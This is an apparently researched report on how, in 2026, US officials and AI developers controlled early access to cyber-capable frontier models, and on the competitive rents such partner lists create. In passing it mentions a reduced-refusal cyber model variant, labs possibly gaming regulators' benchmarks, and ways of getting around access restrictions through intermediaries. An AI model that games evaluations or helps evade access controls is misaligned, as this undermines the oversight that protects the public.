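Altman told employees the news at a question-and-answer session on Wednesday, June 24, according to The Information. He also spoke to Lutnick that day. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release. The Decoder notes that Lutnick called even after OpenAI had shared its plans with senior officials, so the company evidently had to satisfy more than one office.

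The preview opened on June 26, the same day as Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. It covered three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, the mid-priced one; and Luna, which was cheap and fast. In its announcement, OpenAI said Sol matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while producing about a third as much text. That result is consistent with the "Mythos-like" capability that reportedly prompted the request. But Sol fell short of the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

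The reason for delaying the other two models is less clear. OpenAI said Terra was roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, and cost half as much. It also said that all three models did much better on a second hacking test when given more time to reason, so officials may have had grounds to treat them as a group. Even so, for two weeks the preview kept most customers from using a cheaper model of similar general ability.

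Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI also wrote that it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the norm, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. In his memo to staff, Altman described the process more bluntly as customer-by-customer approval.

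Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch its models broadly, citing a person familiar with the situation. CAISI had run more tests, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. The company released all three models to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

A White House official objected to the phrase "green light," telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. That correctly describes the executive order, but Axios' source was describing what OpenAI had been waiting for.

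### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software vulnerabilities so that the right people can fix them. The June executive order had provided for such a clearinghouse, and Anthropic had already promised to take part in one. Officials don't need to choose a developer's customers to run it.

According to summaries of a CNBC story by Constantin and Quartz, Gold Eagle would require Anthropic and OpenAI to get Washington's approval before bringing partners into the launch of a new model. The requirement would cover Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent program for its cybersecurity model. Until then, the companies had chosen these partners themselves.

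The White House denied CNBC's report, again through an unnamed official, who said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies." Axios had received almost the same statement about GPT-5.6. The official was talking about releases, though, while CNBC's report was about partner lists. A government could let a developer choose the launch date and still want a say over who gets the model first. But "scope" might include partner lists, in which case the two accounts contradict each other.

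CNBC's report is plausible mainly because Gold Eagle, as CNBC described it, would have made routine something the government had just done twice. Lutnick had attached a list of approved organizations to his letter in June, and OpenAI had given officials the names of its preview partners. But CNBC was describing a plan, and its story cited two people. The summaries attribute the account of Gold Eagle's new role to only one of them.

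### The secret framework

The executive order gave officials until August 1 to set up the voluntary review process. On August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same confirmation without further detail. On August 4 White House staff went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

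The White House did not plan to publish its AI framework, a document about hacking tools, according to three people familiar with the discussions who spoke to Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The tests and the threshold for a covered model are classified, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the framework itself is not. Officials could therefore have released the procedure and kept the tests secret.

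Reporters disagree about how much the leading developers knew before the meeting. Constantin writes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those three companies and Meta had yet to see the details. Both accounts could be true if the final text differed from the draft. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations the government was already doing. If so, developers that had been through one would have found it fairly familiar. A company that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join without having read about the process.

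The framework stayed unpublished for weeks despite public pressure to release it. Stan reported on September 9 that a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for its release. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that it was still out of public view. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether a participating developer could still share a model with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Anthropic had relied on Britain's AI Security Institute to help test Fable 5.

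### Releases from September to November

On September 1, Anthropic put an upgraded model, Fable 5.1, on general sale and limited its counterpart, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Access was divided the same way as in June, but this time there was no public standoff.

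Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases, starting with businesses. OpenAI said Astra was its first model to cross the "critical" cybersecurity threshold, which GPT-5.6 had stayed under (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Astra had been on hold about a month earlier for triggering safety protocols.

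OpenAI therefore had its own reasons to go slowly, and it isn't clear whether officials asked it to. In June, GPT-5.6 started with about 20 companies that officials had seen on a list, although it was below the critical level. Astra was above that level, so it is still odd that it apparently started with a much wider group. The reason may be that the new framework moved the government's testing to before the launch, where customers would not notice it, or that officials had become more relaxed.

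OpenAI pulled another release at the end of September over security worries, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected GPT-6.1 to face delays. By November, though, ordinary paying customers were getting OpenAI's newest models immediately. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, the company released both models in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API on November 17. Individual subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans got both. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* likewise lists the company's latest public model as available to individual subscribers, to developers, and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

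Gating may have continued despite these launches, because the order allows government testing before a preview and developers have no duty to announce it. On launch day, a customer might not be able to tell a model that went through a month of review from one that went through none.

### Documents and unnamed sources

The evidence for these events is uneven. Some of it comes from letters and company statements that are public or that reporters have quoted at length, but other parts rely on anonymous sources.

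| Episode | What letters, company statements and named officials establish | What rests on unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown | Commerce required a license for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut off both models | Anthropic brushed off Amazon's warning and resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 |
| Return of the Anthropic models | Lutnick exempted the organizations in Annex A, then withdrew the controls | What each side said and offered in the daily talks |
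| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI limited the launch at the government's request and told officials who its partners were | The July "green light" |
| Gold Eagle | Executive Order 14409 provided for a vulnerability clearinghouse | The White House would use Gold Eagle to approve partner lists |
| August framework | The order called for a voluntary process by August 1 | The White House finished it on time and did not plan to publish it |

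Altman's memo falls between the two columns. It is a written statement by the person best placed to know what the government had asked of OpenAI, but the public has it only through The Information's reporting. It deserves more weight than an anonymous remark, particularly since Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's control to his own staff. The White House's denials also come from unnamed officials, so they are no better sourced than the claims they deny.

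Lutnick's June 26 letter is the strongest evidence that the government chose among American users. Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, signed a list of organizations that could have Mythos 5 while everyone else waited. OpenAI's own announcement proves that there was a request and a shared list of names, and the memo makes approval of individual customers likely. The evidence for a permanent system of approved partner lists is the weakest, because it depends on CNBC's account of what Gold Eagle was going to do.

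## Who gets early access, and who is left out?

Developers chose most of the organizations that had early access to restricted models in 2026. Anthropic picked about 200 for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI picked the members of Daybreak, its cybersecurity program. In late June, federal officials had a say in two shorter lists, one of more than 100 American institutions for Mythos 5 and one of around 20 customers for GPT-5.6. Most of the publicly named members are large technology, security or consulting companies.

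### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's eleven outside launch partners were all American. They were Apple, JPMorganChase, three cloud companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), the chipmakers Broadcom and Nvidia, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it on April 7.

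Anthropic gave partners the model to find and fix flaws in their most important systems, for example by scanning code or running test attacks. Microsoft's cloud catalog entry, *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)*, described access more loosely, as "prioritized for defensive cybersecurity use cases," and also advertised the model's general coding ability. This leaves unclear whether a partner could use the model for ordinary product development, which would be worth much more to it commercially.

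Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits. An even split among the first 50 or so partners would give each up to $2 million, though Anthropic did not announce how it would divide the credits. Afterwards, partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). That was four to five times what OpenAI later charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

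The program roughly quadrupled in size on June 2. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, with better coverage of power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. 9to5Mac (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the new members included Samsung and NATO. Each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list.

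*Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Glasswing was invite-only, although open-source maintainers could apply through a separate program. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations that wanted an invitation had spent two months pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

### Daybreak

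OpenAI gave more people access sooner. By May its vetting program, Trusted Access for Cyber, included hundreds of organizations and "thousands of individual defenders," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software*. More than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, joined a related effort to find and fix their flaws, ITPro reported.

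The Daybreak Cyber Partner Program is narrower and is for companies that want to build OpenAI's models into the security products and services they sell. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) named 16 partners. Nine were consulting and service companies, including Accenture, IBM, KPMG and PwC, and seven were technology companies, including Cloudflare and Fortinet. The program's website lists 20 security vendors, including some that were not among those 16, such as Okta and Darktrace. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks appear on both Daybreak lists and were also Glasswing launch partners, so they had early access to restricted models from both developers.

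Daybreak has two levels, Blue for a broad range of defensive work and Red for more specialized jobs such as penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a client's systems. Blue partners get general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Some members also get GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer risky requests. CyberScoop reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests in one test, while ordinary Sol completed 1.5%.

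Depending on the work, OpenAI may require identity checks, a defined scope for each test, activity logs and human oversight. Partners cannot pass the model on to their customers, who get only the results. OpenAI has published a form for companies that want to join, but warns that submitting it "does not guarantee program inclusion, model access, or a production timeline." The company announced no separate price for either level.

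### The two lists that officials approved

Annex A, Lutnick's list for Mythos 5, included about half as many organizations as Glasswing had before the shutdown. Anthropic called the listed organizations "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" and said it was working to "restore their access," which suggests that many were existing Glasswing members.

Much less is known about the GPT-5.6 group. OpenAI did not disclose the companies' names or even what kinds of organizations they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that customers could get the model through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, among other routes. A small software company could have afforded any of the three models but could not buy them without approval. Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and Luna, the cheapest, cost $1 and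 $6.

The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group* (2026) called both the OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements "government-managed access lists." That is accurate, but developers seem to have supplied most of the candidates. OpenAI gave officials the names of its preview partners, and Anthropic already had a customer list for Mythos. Officials could remove a company from consideration, but there is little sign that they looked for companies the developers had overlooked. If they didn't, a company had to get a developer's attention before officials would consider it.

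Officials also have a continuing role in one of Anthropic's own programs. In October Anthropic reorganized access to its strongest cybersecurity capabilities into three tiers. It reviews every application for the top tier "in collaboration with the US government," according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Existing Glasswing members move into that tier. New applicants must prove that they are authorized to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfer networks, and explain what they cannot do with a lower tier.

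### Known criteria and guesses

Anthropic has published some of its reasons for admitting organizations, but officials have published none of theirs. Any account of the officials' criteria therefore depends on which organizations were admitted and what the developers have disclosed.

| Possible criterion | Developers' own programs | Lists that officials approved |
|---|---|---|
| Software or infrastructure that many people depend on | Anthropic published this in June | Likely for Mythos 5, unknown for GPT-5.6 |
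| Ability to keep the model secure | Anthropic has published detailed rules, and OpenAI lists typical safeguards | Unknown |
| Nationality | Both companies admitted foreign firms | Very likely for Mythos 5, unknown for GPT-5.6 |
| Size | A guess from the named members | Unknown |
| Existing customer relationship | A guess | A guess |

Size is hard to separate from importance, because the companies with the most widely used software also tend to be the biggest. Open-source projects offer a partial test. Many have little money and few or no paid staff, but both developers sought them out because other software depends on them. The developers therefore seem to care more about importance than size, which helps a small project that maintains a popular library but not a startup with few customers.

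Only circumstantial evidence suggests that being an existing customer helps a company get early access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were selling Anthropic's models before they became Glasswing partners. A developer that has to choose 20 companies quickly may prefer those that have already signed a contract and passed a security check. But neither developer has described this as a criterion, and outsiders can't check whether it was one for GPT-5.6 because the names of the chosen companies are still secret.

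Security is the best documented criterion. Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, requires organizations to use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. The rules get stricter on December 15. The middle tier, Red Team Access, requires much more, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. The top tier adds single sign-on and malware protection. Anthropic also caps users at 75 in the middle tier and 25 in the top one.

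These rules address the risk that an attacker could steal a partner's login and use the model to break into other systems. They also favor organizations that already have a security department. A large bank probably meets most of the requirements already, while a ten-person company might have to buy new equipment and change how everyone logs in.

### Small firms and independent researchers

Small security firms and independent researchers waited about six months longer than the launch partners for a regular way to apply for Mythos. Anthropic opened the new tiers on October 6. Individuals, including bug bounty hunters, can apply for Defense Access with a government ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The model had also become cheaper by November. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview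 cost.

Some firms had partial access sooner. The security company ArmorCode, which was not a Glasswing launch partner, joined the Cyber Verification Program in August (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). At that point the program only loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and did not include Mythos. A company with "verified access" could therefore still have a weaker model than Glasswing members had.

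Red Team Access, which penetration-testing firms need for their main work, is open only to organizations. A firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation or with recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and show evidence of recent work. A new startup could therefore have trouble qualifying, even if its founders are excellent. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

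A firm that wants to serve clients needs a second approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's own staff run the model, and for defensive products that hide the model from the customer. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. That limit reduces the chance of misuse but also rules out a type of product that a startup might want to build.

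Access can also depend on the cloud provider. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock mostly cannot join the program yet, because Bedrock doesn't support the human review of suspicious activity that Anthropic requires by default. Organizations exempt from Anthropic's data-retention rules are an exception. Google's and Microsoft's cloud customers can apply for all three tiers.

### Companies and governments in allied countries

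Foreign organizations had more access under the developers' programs than under Annex A. Anthropic expanded Glasswing abroad in June, and OpenAI's August partners included Capgemini of France and two British companies, Sophos and NCC Group. But Annex A restored access to Mythos 5 only for American institutions, so foreign Glasswing members had to wait while some of their American counterparts resumed work.

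Semafor reported that the US government had objected to Anthropic sharing Mythos with partners it considered too close to China, reportedly including a telecommunications provider in South Korea, a US ally. This suggests that officials looked at a company's business ties as well as where it was based. They published no standard for judging those ties, so a foreign company could not check in advance whether officials would object.

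European officials said they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington, and in late June many foreign governments did not know when they would get access to Mythos or Fable. NATO had reportedly gained access as an organization earlier that month, but its member governments did not necessarily get their own.

There is even less evidence about foreign banks. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, and finance was not one of the industries that Anthropic highlighted when it expanded the program in June. Some of the unnamed members may be foreign banks. If none are, banks in London or Frankfurt had to defend their systems for months without a tool that an American competitor was using. They could apply for the lower two tiers from October, because Anthropic's published rules for those tiers do not require applicants to be American.

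### Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities

Executive Order 14409 told agencies to help small operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate." The text on the White House website names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Community banks welcomed the provision, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. Several chief executives of the largest banks had already met Anthropic executives, the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair at the White House about six weeks before the order.

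Glasswing was a poor fit for these small organizations. An attack on a single rural hospital can be deadly, but it would not meet the standard of affecting 100 million people. An attack on a company that makes record-keeping software for thousands of hospitals might well meet it. Under Anthropic's approach, a small hospital would benefit mainly when its suppliers fixed their products.

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described plans to add another indirect route by putting the model inside security products that hospitals, utilities and financial companies already use. A hospital would receive a warning or a suggested patch, which its staff would still have to install, but it could not give the model its own instructions. Companies on Claude's Enterprise plan could also start using Mythos 5 to scan their own code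 on the day of the announcement. Both arrangements lower the risk of misuse.

The government's main contribution was Gold Eagle, which gives infrastructure operators a channel to federal agencies and AI companies. S&P Global also describes a program by the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, to help its members assess and improve their security. Both could be useful, but neither gives utilities access to a frontier model.

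Since October, small utilities and community banks have been able to apply directly to Anthropic. The company says Defense Access, which is available on ordinary Team plans, suits most operators of critical infrastructure. The order's promise has led to several ways to get help, but there is no good evidence yet that many small operators have received it. There is no public count of how many rural hospitals, community banks or local utilities have used the direct route, and neither developer has named one as a partner in its main announcements.

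### Exclusion without a government order

Many of the organizations without early access would have lacked it even if the government had not intervened. Anthropic never intended to sell Mythos 5 to the general public, but the June restrictions also cut off partners it had already accepted, especially foreign ones. The government had a larger effect on access to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had expected to start with more customers.

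When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it also gave some cybersecurity customers access before other paying customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. People on the free and cheapest plans did not get access. The cybersecurity customers may have gone first for safety reasons, but leaving out the cheapest plans looks more like ordinary pricing.

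Anthropic went further in November. In a November 30 essay, Dario Amodei disclosed that the company had recently "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that existing models, including Fable 5.2, stayed on sale.

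Some coverage conflated this pause on general release with another decision in the same essay, to delay the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, to January. The training delay has a target date, but the pause lasts until the classifiers improve. The pause also affects customers sooner, because it holds back models that Anthropic had been preparing to launch.

Amodei described these steps as "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and nothing in his account suggests that officials asked for them. He was also arguing for legislation to slow the whole industry, so the pause served partly as an example to competitors and lawmakers. Customers waiting for the new models were in much the same position as those who could not buy GPT-5.6 in June, except that this time the developer had made the decision alone.

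The pause applies to general release, so selected partners can still get a model first, as they did with Mythos Preview. Johnson reports that Anthropic has also given outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models. They include the nonprofit METR and the consulting company Accenture, which is also a Daybreak partner. The evaluators' job is to test the models, but Accenture also sells AI and security services to companies that cannot yet use those models.

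## How does approval become a competitive advantage?

Approval gives a company an advantage only if some of its competitors lack it. If every bank can buy the same model on the same day, all of them may serve their customers better, but none gains an advantage over the others. If only some can buy it, the approved banks may earn a regulatory rent, which is profit a firm earns because rules keep competitors out, not because its product is better or cheaper. These two sources of profit are hard to separate in practice, since a bank with a better model may well offer a better product. The rent is the part of the bank's profit that would disappear if its competitors could buy the model too.

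Economists worked out most of the theory between 1971 and 1983, using cases such as oil quotas, import permits and antitrust disputes.

### Why companies want limits on entry

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that the US oil industry sought import quotas rather than a cash subsidy because existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new company that entered the business. By his figures, the quotas cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, while the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. When the government controls entry instead, existing companies don't have to share the benefit with newcomers. Stigler pointed out that the federal airline regulator had not let in one new major carrier since Congress created it in 1938.

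The same reasoning applies to AI models. If the government paid part of every company's AI bill, competitors would get the money too, and customers would probably end up with much of it through lower prices. By contrast, a company on a list of 20 companies approved to use a model shares its advantage with only 19 others.

Stigler went further and claimed that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Fifty years later, an essay in ProMarket called this overclaiming. Some of Stigler's evidence was also weak. In his analysis of why states licensed some occupations earlier than others, more than half of the estimates were not statistically significant.

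Stigler's broad claim also fits the events of June 2026 poorly. Anthropic disputed the order against it, and OpenAI objected to the process it had agreed to. These events seem closer to the cases Stigler allowed for, in which governments thrust regulation on an industry. But a company can earn a rent from a rule it opposed, as long as the rule keeps its competitors out.

### Competing for a license

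When a permit is valuable, companies will spend money to get one. Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) studies import licenses, which let the holder buy goods at the world price and sell them at a higher price at home. In a sample of Turkish imports from 1968, goods worth 547 million lira on arrival cost importers 1,443 million after duties and fees, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. Krueger allowed importers a 50% markup for ordinary business costs and attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licenses. She estimated that rents of all kinds in India came to 7.3% of national income in 1964.

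How companies compete depends on how officials hand out the licenses. When Indian officials allocated them according to factory capacity, a company could benefit from building capacity it didn't need. When officials used their own judgment, companies could compete by making trips to the capital, moving their offices there, or hiring officials' relatives and the officials themselves after they retired. The customer lists of 2026 had no published criteria, so they resemble the second system.

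This spending is wasteful because it mostly changes who gets a license and doesn't create more of them. In Krueger's model, people keep competing for licenses until doing so pays no better than ordinary work, so society loses resources worth as much as the rents. That is probably an upper limit. David Henderson notes in an encyclopedia entry that Krueger did not estimate how much of the rents people spent competing for them, and that the economist Gordon Tullock tentatively thought such spending was not very large in democracies.

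### Gaining from a competitor's higher costs

A company can also profit from a rule that leaves all its competitors in business. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways to hurt a competitor. A large firm can cut its prices until the competitor quits, but it loses money now in the hope of earning it back later. Or it can raise the competitor's costs. The competitor soon produces less, so the large firm can charge more or sell more immediately. The paper includes product standards and other government regulations among the ways to raise a competitor's costs, and notes that a mandatory standard could exclude competitors while costing the large firm almost nothing.

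A security rule that applies to every company can still benefit a large firm if it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's average cost. Suppose the rule adds $5 to a small firm's cost of serving each extra customer and $1 to a large firm's average cost. If the market price rises by $3, the large firm earns $2 more on every sale. If customers could easily buy something else, the price would hardly rise and the large firm would lose money because of the rule.

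In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, a large firm chooses to raise its rivals' costs. When the government controls access to AI models, officials make the rules, so higher costs for small firms don't prove that a large firm planned them.

### Earlier use of a better tool

Business users benefit most directly. An approved software company can fix bugs, finish features and sign customers while its competitors wait for access. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that early adopters of AI often gain from learning sooner and from being first to expand, and that the benefits reach more people later as costs fall. The advantage from learning sooner probably lasts longest, because a company that has spent six months finding out which jobs to give a model keeps that knowledge when everyone else gets access.

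Competitors may also fall behind because they invest less. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI and also makes applications that compete with its customers'. In the model, an application maker that gets worse AI service gains less from improving the rest of its product, so it puts in less effort.

Developers already have this conflict of interest. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, competes with Cursor and other products built on Anthropic's models. A developer always has its own model first, so any limit on outside customers, even one that officials impose for security reasons, could give the developer's applications a lead. Besanson found no public evidence as of April that Anthropic had favored Claude Code.

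A cloud host can use a restricted model to attract customers, who may then move their data and software to that host and be slow to leave. This adds to an advantage the biggest hosts already had. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) argues that large technology companies can effectively pick winners and losers through their control of computing power, data, models and distribution.

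A preview's terms can limit all of these gains. A partner allowed to use a model only for defensive security work gets safer systems but no help designing its next product. The lead can also be short-lived. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, described "constant leapfrogging" between AI labs in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

### Compliance costs

Meeting a security rule can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose approval costs $5 million in equipment, legal work and staff time. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in annual sales, but 10% for one with $50 million. The large company can recover the cost with a tiny price increase, while the small one may decide not to apply.

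Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can handle the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far better than small innovators, and the financial reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman argued that a rule can improve safety and still reduce competition. Anthropic's security requirements for its cyber tiers may have both effects.

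Developers need technical experts to work with government testers. Anthropic and OpenAI could both spare them, but a startup with one model and thirty employees would struggle to. Companies that host models have to add whatever monitoring a developer or official demands, and even one as large as Amazon may not do so immediately.

Politics can also favor small companies. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The instruction in Executive Order 14409 to help rural hospitals and community banks looks like a similar case.

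### Know-how and contacts

A company that has been through a review knows whom to call, what testers ask for and which problems cause delays. It can prepare its next application faster, and that application probably has a better chance of success. This advantage is larger when the rules are secret, because experience is the main way to learn them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which 28 groups signed in September, warned that sharing the White House framework only with the largest AI companies put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage and could "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs." This was a prediction, and the letter did not name a lab that had already lost business. The disadvantage would arise because a developer that has never seen the framework can't design its testing around it.

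Some of this know-how has nothing to do with safety. Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, told Axios that labs might try to "game" the benchmarks that regulators use. A lab that has watched several reviews can better guess what a classified test measures, and it can use that knowledge to build a safer model or just to get a better score.

The contacts that help hosts and business users depend on who picks the customers. When Anthropic alone chose its Glasswing partners, a company needed to know people at Anthropic. Once officials also had a say, it helped to know people in Washington. Banks, cloud companies and defense contractors already employ lobbyists there, but most startups don't.

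### Approval as a signal

Some buyers will treat approval as evidence of quality. A hospital choosing a security vendor can't easily test the vendor's products against a skilled attacker, but it can ask whether a leading AI developer or a government agency has checked the company. An approved vendor may therefore win the contract even if it never uses the restricted model for that hospital.

A signal like this is informative only if weaker companies find it harder to get. Buyers can learn something about a firm's security from its membership if the program admits firms for having good security, but not if it admits them because they are existing customers or know the right people. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said that trusted-partner membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America," but the criteria are unclear, so buyers have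 little idea what membership proves. OpenAI also did not publish the names of its GPT-5.6 partners, so those companies could benefit from the signal only if they announced their own membership.

Hosts can use approval in the same way, particularly when they sell to banks and agencies that want an authorized place to run a model. For developers, approval may mostly protect the value they already have. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the June restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors. The fear was that AI labs would be worth less if the government could delay their most valuable products. Prompt approval would remove that worry without necessarily making a lab worth more than before.

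### Reselling access

Krueger's importers made money by selling goods that other merchants could not import. A company with access to a restricted AI model usually sells a service instead. A consulting company in Daybreak, for example, can run the model on a client's code and charge for the findings. The client pays the consultant's margin on top of the cost of the model.

Competition limits that margin. The only consulting company with access can charge almost as much as the findings are worth to the client. If sixteen companies have access, the price should fall toward the cost of doing the work. Cloud hosts take a cut when they sell a developer's model, and they also have less room to raise that cut when three of them offer the same model.

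The developer can also take some of the extra profit from restricted access by raising its price, so officials who limit the number of customers don't decide who keeps that profit. If access is worth $2 million a month to an approved company, the developer could in principle charge nearly that much. The high price of Mythos Preview isn't good evidence that developers do this, because the model may also have cost more to run than its competitors.

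Some excluded firms may buy access without permission. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists API access through an intermediary and comparable foreign models among the ways around a restriction. Every firm that gains access through an intermediary reduces the approved companies' lead, but it may also defeat the security purpose of the list.

### A formula for the value of approval

A simple formula shows when it makes sense for a company to seek approval:

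V = p × g × (T + L) − F

- V is the expected value of applying.
- p is the chance that the company gets approved.
- g is the gap in monthly profit between having access and lacking it.
- T is the exclusivity window in months, the time during which approved firms have the model and others do not.
- L is the number of months of advantage that remain after the window closes.
- F is the cost of seeking approval, which the company pays even if officials or the developer turn it down.

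Earlier use, a useful signal and reselling raise g. Learning and long contracts add to L. Know-how and contacts raise p and lower F. Compliance costs are part of F, but they can also raise g for companies that pay them by keeping some competitors out.

Suppose a company has an 80% chance of approval (p = 0.8), would earn $2 million more a month with access, and must spend $5 million to apply.

| | Short window | Break-even | Long window |
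|---|---|---|---|
| Months of advantage (T + L) | 0.5 + 0 | 3.125 in total | 12 + 6 |
| Expected benefit, p × g × (T + L) | $0.8 million | $5 million | $28.8 million |
| Cost, F | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Value of applying, V | −$4.2 million | $0 | $23.8 million |

Each expected month of advantage is worth $1.6 million (0.8 × $2 million), so the company needs 3.125 months to recover its $5 million. Each extra month of the window or its after-effects adds another $1.6 million. If the company were approved three months after its competitors in a 12-month program, T would drop from 12 to 9 and V would fall by $4.8 million.

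The short window loses money only because applying is expensive. A company that already has a contract with the developer and has passed its security checks might have an application cost (F) close to zero, and would then come out about $0.8 million ahead. Short previews can therefore be profitable for companies with existing ties to the developer while losing money for others.

A company might also accept a loss on one application to do better on the next. Suppose going through the short preview raises its chance of approval for the next model from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the cost from $5 million to $2 million. If that model has the long window, V rises from $23.8 million to $30.4 million. This $6.6 million gain is larger than the $4.2 million loss on the first application.

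The formula also shows how the waste Krueger describes could arise. With the long window, the company could spend up to $28.8 million on its application before it would do better not to apply. If the number of places is fixed, much of that money would only improve its chances at the expense of other applicants.

For simplicity, the formula treats g as constant, but the gap would probably shrink after the window closes. L is therefore best read as the equivalent number of months with the gap at its full size.

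### Extra profit and avoided loss

The monthly gap g is the profit an approved company gains compared with before anyone had the model, plus the loss it avoids. Without access, its profit would have fallen below that earlier level as approved competitors took its customers.

The mix depends on how many competitors have access. *How to License Intangible Property* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) studies a research lab that licenses an invention to competing companies. It finds that the companies' demands for licenses depend on each other, so each company has to consider who else will have a license when it works out what one is worth. The invented figures below keep g at $2 million a month and change only the number of approved competitors.

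| Monthly profit | Few competitors approved | Most competitors approved |
|---|---|---|
| Old level | $10 million | $10 million |
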